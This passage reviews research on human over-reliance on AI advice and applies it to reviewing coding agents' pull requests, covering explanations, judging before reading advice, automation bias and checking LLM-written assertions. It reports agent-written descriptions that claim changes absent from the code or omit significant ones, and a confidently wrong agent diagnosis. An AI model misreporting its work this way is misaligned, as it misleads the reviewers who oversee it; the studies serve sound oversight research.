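Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is a choice people make about effort. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, which takes no effort now but may turn out to be a mistake, or engage with the task by checking the answer or doing the work alone. People engage when the effort seems worthwhile. The researchers argue that explanations in earlier experiments had no benefit because they saved no effort. When the task is to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's argument takes about as much work as reading the passage. When the task is to guess the calories in a photo of food, guessing the calories of each ingredient the AI lists and adding them up is about as hard as guessing the total without the AI.

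In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes are useful for studying over-reliance because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much easier than finding a route. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in earlier work. In harder ones, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Over-reliance fell further when explanations took less effort to follow, and it also fell when people were paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people valued explanations more highly when they were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

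*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer benefit with ordinary prose. The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 students saw the answers in a different form. "Recovery" means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and then choosing the right one.

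| | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both columns, so the effect can't just be a shift towards accepting everything. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, the score rose from 45% to 68%, while the medical students' barely moved. This is good evidence that a rationale can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

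It is unclear how far this result generalises, because the recovery figures come from only four questions and 20 students per group. Students corrected the wrong answer in 38 of 80 cases (47.5%) with explanations and 22 of 80 (27.5%) without them. A visible slip in one or two of the four wrong explanations could account for much of that difference. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

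The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, which ask the solver to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy. In another study with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups got answers from different models.

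### Is it the cost of checking?

One rule might reconcile these findings, which is that an explanation helps when it is easier to check than the answer. The mazes fit because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them around this idea. The visual puzzles fit too, because a reader has to translate a verbal account of a pattern back into shapes before checking it. Kim's contradictions fit because a reader needs no outside knowledge to see that two statements can't both be true. Checking a source takes a click and some reading, which is usually less work than researching the question from scratch. The experienced physicians in Xu's study could presumably check the explanations easily because they knew the subject.

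The medical students' results also fit the rule, but one of their cases shows that it is too simple. A 68-year-old man has had a heart attack and has very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The AI gives 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, a drug mainly for triglycerides. Its explanation consists of the man's blood results and a claim that statins should come first for such patients. A student can check the blood results against the case in a few seconds, but they would match whichever drug the model rated higher. The answer depends on whether statins take priority over fibrates at that triglyceride level, and the student can't check that without answering the exam question.

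Parts of an explanation can be very easy to check and still be useless as evidence. Checking one of Kayser's misleading texts even does harm, because a doctor who finds that the description is largely accurate becomes more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Spitzer's experiment shows the opposite danger. The explanations were wrong but the advice was right, and participants could open a description of the three styles with one click. Anyone who used it to catch the false explanation had a reason to reject correct advice.

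The law-school questions are the hardest to fit to the rule. Checking an argument for an option is plausibly easier than finding one, which would explain the benefit. But the expert explanations should have been just as easy to check, and they helped much less. Cohen and colleagues had taken them from Bansal's experiment, where explanations had not helped either. Perhaps the model's explanations went through the options more explicitly, or the model's arguments for wrong answers were bad and the experts' were not. Nobody measured how much effort checking took, so the result is consistent with the rule, but the rule does not predict it.

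A better rule needs two quantities, the cost of a check and how likely the check is to expose a mistake. Checking is worth the time when

chance the work is wrong × share of wrong work the check exposes × cost of accepting wrong work > cost of the check

Suppose, for the London job, that 20% of the agent's diagnoses are wrong and that accepting a wrong one wastes ten hours. The reviewer can confirm in ten minutes that the backups exist and are heavy. If that check would expose 5% of wrong diagnoses, it saves 0.2 × 0.05 × 600 = 6 minutes on average, less than the time it takes. Arranging one run without backups might take 30 minutes of work and expose 90% of wrong diagnoses of this kind. That saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 600 = 108 minutes on average, so the longer check is the better use of the reviewer's time.

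If an agent were good enough that only 1% of its diagnoses were wrong, then by the same formula the run without backups would take 30 minutes and save an average of 5.4, so it would be sensible for a reviewer to skip it. This kind of over-reliance doesn't come from inattention, and a better explanation would fix it only by making the decisive check quicker.

### Choosing what to show

Showing rationales is most justified when reviewers reject too much good work. Students who saw only the AI's answers to the law-school questions rejected more than a third of the correct ones and scored lower than the AI would have alone. Rationales also make sense for reviewers who know less than the agent, at least when a false acceptance is easy to reverse. In both cases, the rationale should include something the reviewer can test, such as the input that triggers the bug or the result the agent expects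 from a specific run.

Withholding explanations suits reviewers who could judge the work themselves, and work where one bad approval would do a lot of damage. In the London case, a reviewer who saw only the retry loop would have had no diagnosis to accept and would have had to ask why the job was timing out. But that reviewer would also have missed the mention of the backups, which gave the idea of a run without them. Withholding explanations also doesn't stop a wrong answer from influencing reviewers. The medical students were only 14.3% accurate when given wrong advice without an explanation.

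A team could withhold explanations from some reviewers. Khanna and colleagues simulated a policy that gives explanations only to less skilled users, and estimate that it would create about 40% more value than giving them to everyone. The simulation relies on exploratory splits of the data, and its dollar totals are unreliable. The paper values universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year, but its inputs (500 million diagnoses, $11,000 per error and a gain of 3.3 percentage points) multiply to about $180 billion.

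Showing sources without the argument has the most promising evidence. In Kim's experiment, sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. For a code change, the equivalents would be the log line, the failing test's output or the page of documentation the agent relied on, but none of these studies tested that substitution. Sources also have to be real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and users rarely clicked on them. Still, a source can contain facts that the agent's argument left out. A link to the backup schedule, for example, would let the London reviewer compare the date of the first backup with the date of the first failure.

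Showing the rationale only on request has the least direct evidence behind it, and none of the designs described above included it. It would save time for reviewers who already agree with the agent, since the argument would do little for them. In Kayser's study, text explanations added about seven seconds to a 36-second decision, and a pull request description can take much longer to read. The drawback is that reviewers will mostly open a rationale when they doubt the change, and sometimes they are right to doubt it. The skilled but unsure medical students were in that position, and explanations of wrong advice lowered their performance by 12.4 points. A team that tries this should choose at random which changes offer the rationale. If reviewers open it mainly on difficult changes, comparing opened and unopened ones will make the rationale look more harmful than it is.

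## Recording a judgement before reading the AI's advice

A team that shows reviewers an agent's rationale also has to decide when to show it. Reviewers who look at the diff and write down their own judgement first can compare the agent's account with it, whereas those who read the account first already have it in mind when they reach the diff. The case for recording a judgement first comes mostly from research on automation bias, which began in aviation, well before language models.

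### Errors of omission and commission

People who use an automated aid can make errors of omission, where they miss something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid against the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many students followed the recommendation even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

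Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace both errors to attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to whatever a reliable aid seems to have covered. They may skip a gauge, or look at it without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey find the problem in experts as well as novices, and conclude that neither practice nor instructions to be careful will eliminate it.

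A recent eye-tracking study of mammography fits that account. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked those cases as clear. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The London pull request makes this kind of omission easy, because a description about database load gives the reviewer no reason to think about clocks.

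Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
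|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody in the study read mammograms without AI. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions therefore overstate the harm from bad advice, because they also include the help from good advice.

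Language models have produced a similar result with doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

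Those scores cover all six cases. If the bad advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them by about 28 points on each. The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent this harm. But it had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped.

### Making people think before they see the advice

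If training and warnings aren't enough, the interface can change instead. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think about a decision before they can take the easy way out. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on another set of meals. Participants looked at a photograph and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. One forcing step made people answer alone before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, after which they could revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third hid it until they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people, and these are the results for picking the ingredient:

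| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 points but did not change overall accuracy. The averages imply that people did worse on the meals where the AI was right. They picked the right ingredient for about 67% of those meals with a forcing step, compared with about 72% when they saw everything at once. If right and wrong advice are weighted equally, the score still rises from about 40% to 47% with forcing, so forcing did more than make people sceptical. Even so, people who had no AI did far better than either group on the meals that the AI got wrong.

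The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, and the published figures combine their results. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that writing an answer down works better than waiting half a minute.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their desire for frequent use fell only from 3.78 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were also the group whose over-reliance clearly fell. Across all the designs, participants performed best when the AI's advice was wrong with the ones they liked and trusted least.

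*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this step on its own with student teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 scenarios, they gave a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched the choices of an expert panel. One group answered before reading the AI's advice and again afterwards, while another read the advice first. Half of the advice was misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil was disengaged.

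| | Judged first | Read the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first reduced over-reliance but did not improve the use of good advice. It may have made that use worse, since the confidence interval allows for a loss of around ten points. This is still a better result than a general shift towards rejecting advice. It also covers reasons as well as decisions, so it is relevant to a reviewer who might approve a good patch with a bad diagnosis. After misleading advice, students who had judged first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI, while those who had read the advice first did worse. Judging first seems to preserve what people could have worked out alone, so it offers little protection to someone who could not have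 worked out the answer.

### When judging first made no difference

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in answering before seeing the AI's analysis among 70 American clinicians. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI alone scored close to 90%, so it gave little bad advice that answering first could have protected clinicians from.

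The trial also showed that letting the AI see the clinician's answers first can undermine the procedure. Clinicians who went first typed their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had gone first. A clinician could easily have mistaken this agreement for an independent second opinion.

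In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested showing people advice only when they disagreed with it. Participants first judged alone whether two photographs showed the same face, then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was no different from when participants saw the verdict at the start. When the AI was wrong, about a quarter of the first answers were wrong in the same way, so nothing prompted those participants to look again. A coding agent's rationale always supports its own change, so a reviewer who reads it only after objecting to the change will never be prompted to reconsider a faulty change they have accepted.

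Forcing steps can also be too demanding. Participants in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply. Writing their own reply before seeing the AI's did not prevent the harm from its errors, and they found it too much effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This is a reason to ask code reviewers for a short judgement of the change rather than their own version of it.

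### What forensic examiners write down first

Forensic laboratories have a stricter version of this idea. A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged, while the suspect's print is clean. An examiner who studies the clean print first may start to see its features in the smudge. Under linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, examiners analyse the crime-scene trace and document what they find before they see the suspect's reference sample. They may revise their notes afterwards, within limits, but must document any changes.

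In code review, the diff and the logs correspond to the trace, and the agent's argument corresponds to the reference sample. But unlike an examiner, who can mark the ridges in a print while knowing nothing about the case, a reviewer can't judge whether code is right without knowing what it should do. Hiding the whole description would leave the reviewer guessing at the purpose of the retry loop. So the reviewer should see the purpose at the start, and the agent's diagnosis and assurances only after recording a judgement.

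### Does a first impression stick?

Anchoring is the tendency of a first value to pull later judgements towards it. It could work against reviewers whether they read the AI's advice before or after recording their own judgement. A description that calls a change simple might bias their reading of the code, or their own first verdict might make them too slow to accept a good argument.

*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) provides direct evidence of the first effect. In the study, 206 students and 50 professionals rated how hard a piece of Java code was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Beforehand, some read that an expert system had rated the code 3, others read that it had rated the code 8, and the rest got no hint. Among students who read the harder of two snippets, the average rating was 4.7 after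 the low hint, 5.3 with no hint and 6.2 after the high hint. The hints affected professionals and students alike, but the code's real difficulty had a much larger effect.

Those are ratings, and a reader can misjudge how hard code is but still understand it. In an earlier experiment by Wyrich with 43 students, a made-up score shown beside the code changed their ratings a great deal but did not affect how well they understood the code. In review, the more likely danger is that a reader who expects easy code stops too soon. Wyrich and colleagues also cite a study of database queries in which people who adapted an existing query worked faster than people who started from scratch, but wrote less accurate queries and were overconfident in them.

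Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested the second effect, anchoring on one's own verdict, in a randomised trial, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. They had 108 computer science researchers review an invented paper. Half saw its main results as an animated chart. The others saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which made the results look weak. After this second group had scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores. Their average score rose from 5.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale, close to the 6.0 from reviewers who had seen the animation from the start. On the score for evidence, which the chart affected most, their revised average slightly exceeded the other group's. The researchers found no significant anchoring.

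The two studies are compatible, because Wyrich's participants saw somebody else's number before they saw the code, while the peer reviewers gave their own scores and then received better evidence. Together they support judging first, but the peer-review result is weak support because the frozen chart had lowered overall scores by only half a point, which left little room for anchoring to show. The correction was also clear and objective, and nobody had to admit a mistake. An agent's argument is rarely that clear. In a small exploratory split, the 13 reviewers who had doubted their own first judgement ended half a point below their counterparts. Unsure reviewers may therefore be more likely to stay anchored to their first scores, though 13 people are too few to establish this.

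### A procedure for code

None of the experiments on judging first used code review, so what follows is an extrapolation. Judging first needs no special software. The reviewer only has to look at the code and record a judgement before opening the AI's advice.

1. **Read the purpose.** The best source is the ticket that a person wrote before the agent started. For the London job, the reviewer needs to know that a nightly report must be ready by morning and that the job has timed out every night since 30 March. If the ticket also contains a guess about the cause, whoever assigns the review should leave it out.
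2. **Read the diff and the raw logs, then write a few lines.** They should cover what the change does, what the reviewer thinks caused the failure, which facts any diagnosis has to explain, and a verdict of accept, reject or unsure with a confidence from 1 to 7. "I don't know the cause" is a perfectly good entry.
3. **Open the rationale, whatever the verdict.** The reviewer compares it with the note, looking first for facts in the note that the agent's account leaves unexplained.
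4. **Record the final verdict beside the first one.** The first note stays as it was.

In the London case, the note might read: "Retries for up to an hour. Cause unknown. Why did this start on 30 March? Unsure, 3." The reviewer hasn't thought of the clocks and may never do so. But when the description blames the new backups, the reviewer has already written down the question of why the failures began on that date, and can check whether the backups explain it. If the backups started two weeks before the first failure, the diagnosis is doubtful. If the reviewer had read the description first, the new backups and the new failures would probably have seemed close enough in time.

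The reviewer should keep the note out of any chat with the agent until the agent has given its own answer. An agent that reads "could this be the time zone?" may agree for the same reason the clinicians' system repeated their diagnoses.

Experiments on advice-taking commonly record participants' judgements before and after they see the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants gave a prediction and a confidence rating, saw the AI's advice with an explanation, and then gave both again. Code reviewers can also usefully record what caused any change of mind, especially whether it was a fact they checked or only the agent's argument. If the code change later turns out to be wrong, the team can see whether the reviewer missed the fault unaided or had doubts and dropped them because of the rationale.

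The log should record changes in every direction, including those that go against the advice. Yan reports that 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice and 19.5% from wrong to right after good advice, but leaves out changes against the advice. Each scenario came with good advice for some students and misleading advice for others, so first answers should have been about equally accurate in both cases. The published figures are consistent with that only if the two missing rates add up to about 18 points. People evidently change their answers on a second look for reasons unrelated to the advice, so a team that counts only the expected changes will overestimate how much the rationale helped or misled them.

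### What it costs, and when to skip it

In the clinicians' trial, answering first added about a minute to cases that took ten and a half minutes, or a minute and a half among clinicians who followed the instructions. Reading an unfamiliar diff without its description will probably add more. Suppose it adds five minutes and, as before, 20% of the agent's diagnoses are wrong and accepting a wrong one wastes ten hours. If judging first prevents 16% of those acceptances, roughly the gain among Yan's students, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.16 × 600 ≈ 19 minutes per diagnosis. It saves more time than it takes as long as more than about 5% of the diagnoses are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it saves about one minute, less than the five it takes.

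The 16% is the least reliable figure in that calculation, because it comes from students choosing among fixed options after reading advice that the researcher had designed to mislead. It will be lower for reviewers who know too little to form a view of the change, because their first verdict is close to a guess. A colleague who knows the scheduler would help them more than a form would.

A team could also limit the procedure to changes where a bad approval would do serious harm. This is safer than limiting it to changes the AI is unsure about, which *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* recommends. That approach works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and the agent in the London case expressed no doubt about the backups. The procedure doesn't have to delay an urgent fix either. In an outage, the team can add the retry loop straight away to get the report out, and the reviewer can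 write the note the next morning before opening the agent's diagnosis.

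## Checking a code change against its description, comments and tests

After recording their own judgement, reviewers open the agent's description and compare it with the code. The change may also come with comments and tests, which are shorter than the code and tempting to read instead. Some researchers propose a similar approach, in which a language model writes assertions (checks that a function's result must satisfy), a person reviews them, and the computer tests the code against them. This works only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

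In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. They saw ten short functions, each with its documentation and an assertion written by a language model, and decided whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

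One such programmer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Programmers were only about 1.45 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one (74 ÷ 51), so if 80% of a model's assertions are correct, approval raises the probability that a given one is correct to about 85%. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But the experiment measured how well people spot mistakes, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

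### An assertion that nine in ten accepted

The widest gap between correct and incorrect assertions came from a function named `common`. It takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it returns [1]. With the variables renamed for clarity, the incorrect assertion was:

```
result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second
                  and result.count(x) == 1])
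```

The part in square brackets keeps each value from the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. The assertion requires the result to equal those values in sorted order. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion identified it as wrong.

A natural way to check it is to look for each requirement from the documentation in the assertion:

| Requirement | Matching part of the assertion |
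|---|---|
| Sorted | `sorted(...)` |
| Common to both lists | `x in first if x in second` |
| Unique | `result.count(x) == 1` |

The assertion looks complete because it has a part for every requirement, but the last part filters nothing out. It counts values in the result, and a correct function never leaves repeats there. With [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the assertion keeps both 1s and drops the 2. It then compares [1, 1] with the function's correct answer, [1], and fails.

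The documentation's examples don't expose the fault. One of them contains a repeated value, but only in the second list, where it doesn't trigger the fault. Swapping the two lists in that example would have made the assertion fail.

In a real project, the failure would look like a bug in `common`. A developer who trusted the assertion might then change the correct function to return repeats.

The correct assertion for `common`, which 92% accepted, checks only that every returned value is in both lists and that the result is sorted without repeats. A broken function that always returned an empty list would pass. The assertion still meets the experiment's definition of correct because it never rejects a right answer, but it would be a poor test to rely on. The programmers also rated how fully each assertion captured its function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated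 only weakly (0.18) with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the assertion could catch.

People sometimes err towards rejection instead of acceptance. For a function named `match_parens`, about 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, and about 82% also rejected the correct one. The programmers could hardly tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one on either function. Only about a dozen people judged each version, so the figures for single functions are rough.

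### Why people missed it

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for five of the functions, including `common`. Many compared clauses, as in the table above. This works well when a requirement is missing altogether. One participant, checking a function that should accept only whole numbers, noticed at once that the assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". But comparing clauses works badly when the assertion has a clause for the requirement and that clause checks something different.

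A counterexample, an input on which the assertion gives the wrong verdict, shows the fault regardless of how the clause looks. Participants used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the counterexample to confirm it. Someone who has matched every clause in the `common` assertion doesn't suspect a fault, so they have no reason to try [1, 1, 2].

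This may also explain why programmers in the main experiment who caught an incorrect assertion spent longer on it than those who accepted it, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97. More time may help people find faults, but people who already suspect a fault also take longer to make sure.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 think-aloud cases, and they were wrong in seven of those 12. Overall they judged 39 of the 50 cases (78%) correctly, whereas the programmers in the main experiment were right only about 56% of the time on a similar mix of the same assertions. Having to explain their reasoning may have made the think-aloud participants more careful, but ten people are too few to establish that.

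### What the comments did

In the main experiment, some assertions came with a comment describing them in ordinary English. Exact comments matched the assertion, over-specified comments were stricter than the assertion, under-specified comments left out a condition, and incorrect comments both added and left out conditions. For the correct `common` assertion, the under-specified comment described the values as sorted and present in both lists, but left out that they were unique.

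Kaufman and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that comments would help. These were the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, comments against no comment | No reliable difference, even for exact comments | No |
| Accuracy, under-specified against exact | Odds of a right answer 42% lower (odds ratio 0.58) | Yes, p = 0.037 |
| Accuracy, under-specified against no comment | 54.3% against 62.7% | Not shown |
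| Confidence, under-specified against no comment | 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5 | Yes, p = 0.005 |

Only under-specified comments significantly lowered accuracy, and only relative to exact comments. The experiment did not show that plainly incorrect comments lowered accuracy, although the paper's abstract attributes the harm to "low-quality explanations".

One possible reason is that an under-specified comment contains nothing false, so checking each statement reveals no errors, whereas an incorrect comment may contradict the code and make the reader suspicious. Mostly accurate descriptions of X-rays similarly misled the doctors in Kayser's study.

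The accuracy result is fragile, though, because the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. They compared three kinds of faulty comment with exact ones, so a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.017. The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger. Comments also slowed programmers from about 94 seconds per assertion to between 105 and 115, without making them more accurate.

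### Descriptions that don't match the code

Pull request descriptions sometimes make false claims about the code change. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents matched their diffs. The score depended on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were seriously inconsistent.

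On 600 requests that two researchers had labelled by hand, about a quarter of those the score flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 45% of the real mismatches. Correcting for both errors would put the true share of mismatches nearer 2.4%, though the labelled sample was not a simple random one.

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type of problem. The most common, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that were not in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

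Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the seriously inconsistent requests and 80.0% of the others. It would be easy to conclude that reviewers notice false descriptions and punish them, but much of the gap comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Separating it from the other four agents gives a different picture:

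| | Accepted, seriously inconsistent | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four agents | 62% of 172 | 82% of 20,400 |
| All five | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |

Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the inconsistent pull requests were unfinished, and that maintainers would have rejected them regardless of the description. Inconsistent requests were still accepted less often after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they say their data can't establish a cause.

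Most descriptions match their code. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. Agents' descriptions matched their diffs at least as well as people's did on four measures of similarity in wording and meaning. Leaving out rejected requests probably makes the agents look better than they are, since maintainers reject mismatched requests more often, according to Gong's figures.

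Neither study measured whether the descriptions correctly explained why a change works. The London description would pass both tests, because it says the code will retry and the diff contains a retry loop. Its false claim is about the database and the backups, so a reviewer could not check it by comparing the description with the diff.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, and 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

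| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| If part of the change remains uncertain, approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If part of the change remains uncertain, block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

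For AI-written changes, respondents also ranked reading the description lower, and running the code higher, among the activities that take up their time. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Some worried about superficial tests. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, its code and tests can share the mistake, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

It makes sense to use tests to investigate a change without treating a pass as enough reason to approve it. But many respondents rely on their own reasoning for approval, and the programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested were poor at spotting wrong assertions while feeling sure of their judgement. How well this reasoning works depends on what "reasoning through critical cases" means in practice. Trying [1, 1, 2] would catch the `common` fault, but reading each clause and agreeing with it would not.

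The survey may exaggerate the contrast. Respondents saw each question about human-written changes first, with the same question about AI-written changes on the same page, which encourages different answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports other answers from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person prepared to take responsibility for it.

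### What reviewers do

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompts that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labeled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

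Participants looked longer at labelled passages. On a complex passage of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes jumped about as far between resting points as they did without the label. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that participants read no more thoroughly, although many said they did. Jump length is a debatable measure of care, because someone who thinks harder about each line may move between lines in the same way. The researchers had put faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is not known whether the extra time helped.

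Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. The prompt is a statement of the code's purpose, which makes it a better standard for checking the code than the agent's own account of what it did.

Two larger experiments suggest that an AI label by itself changes reviewers' verdicts little. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers rate four pieces of code each. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a senior colleague. Singh and colleagues,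 in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed revisions. According to Rahman and colleagues, the AI label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A team worried about accepting incorrect code may therefore gain more from asking agents for smaller, simpler changes than from labelling the agents' work.

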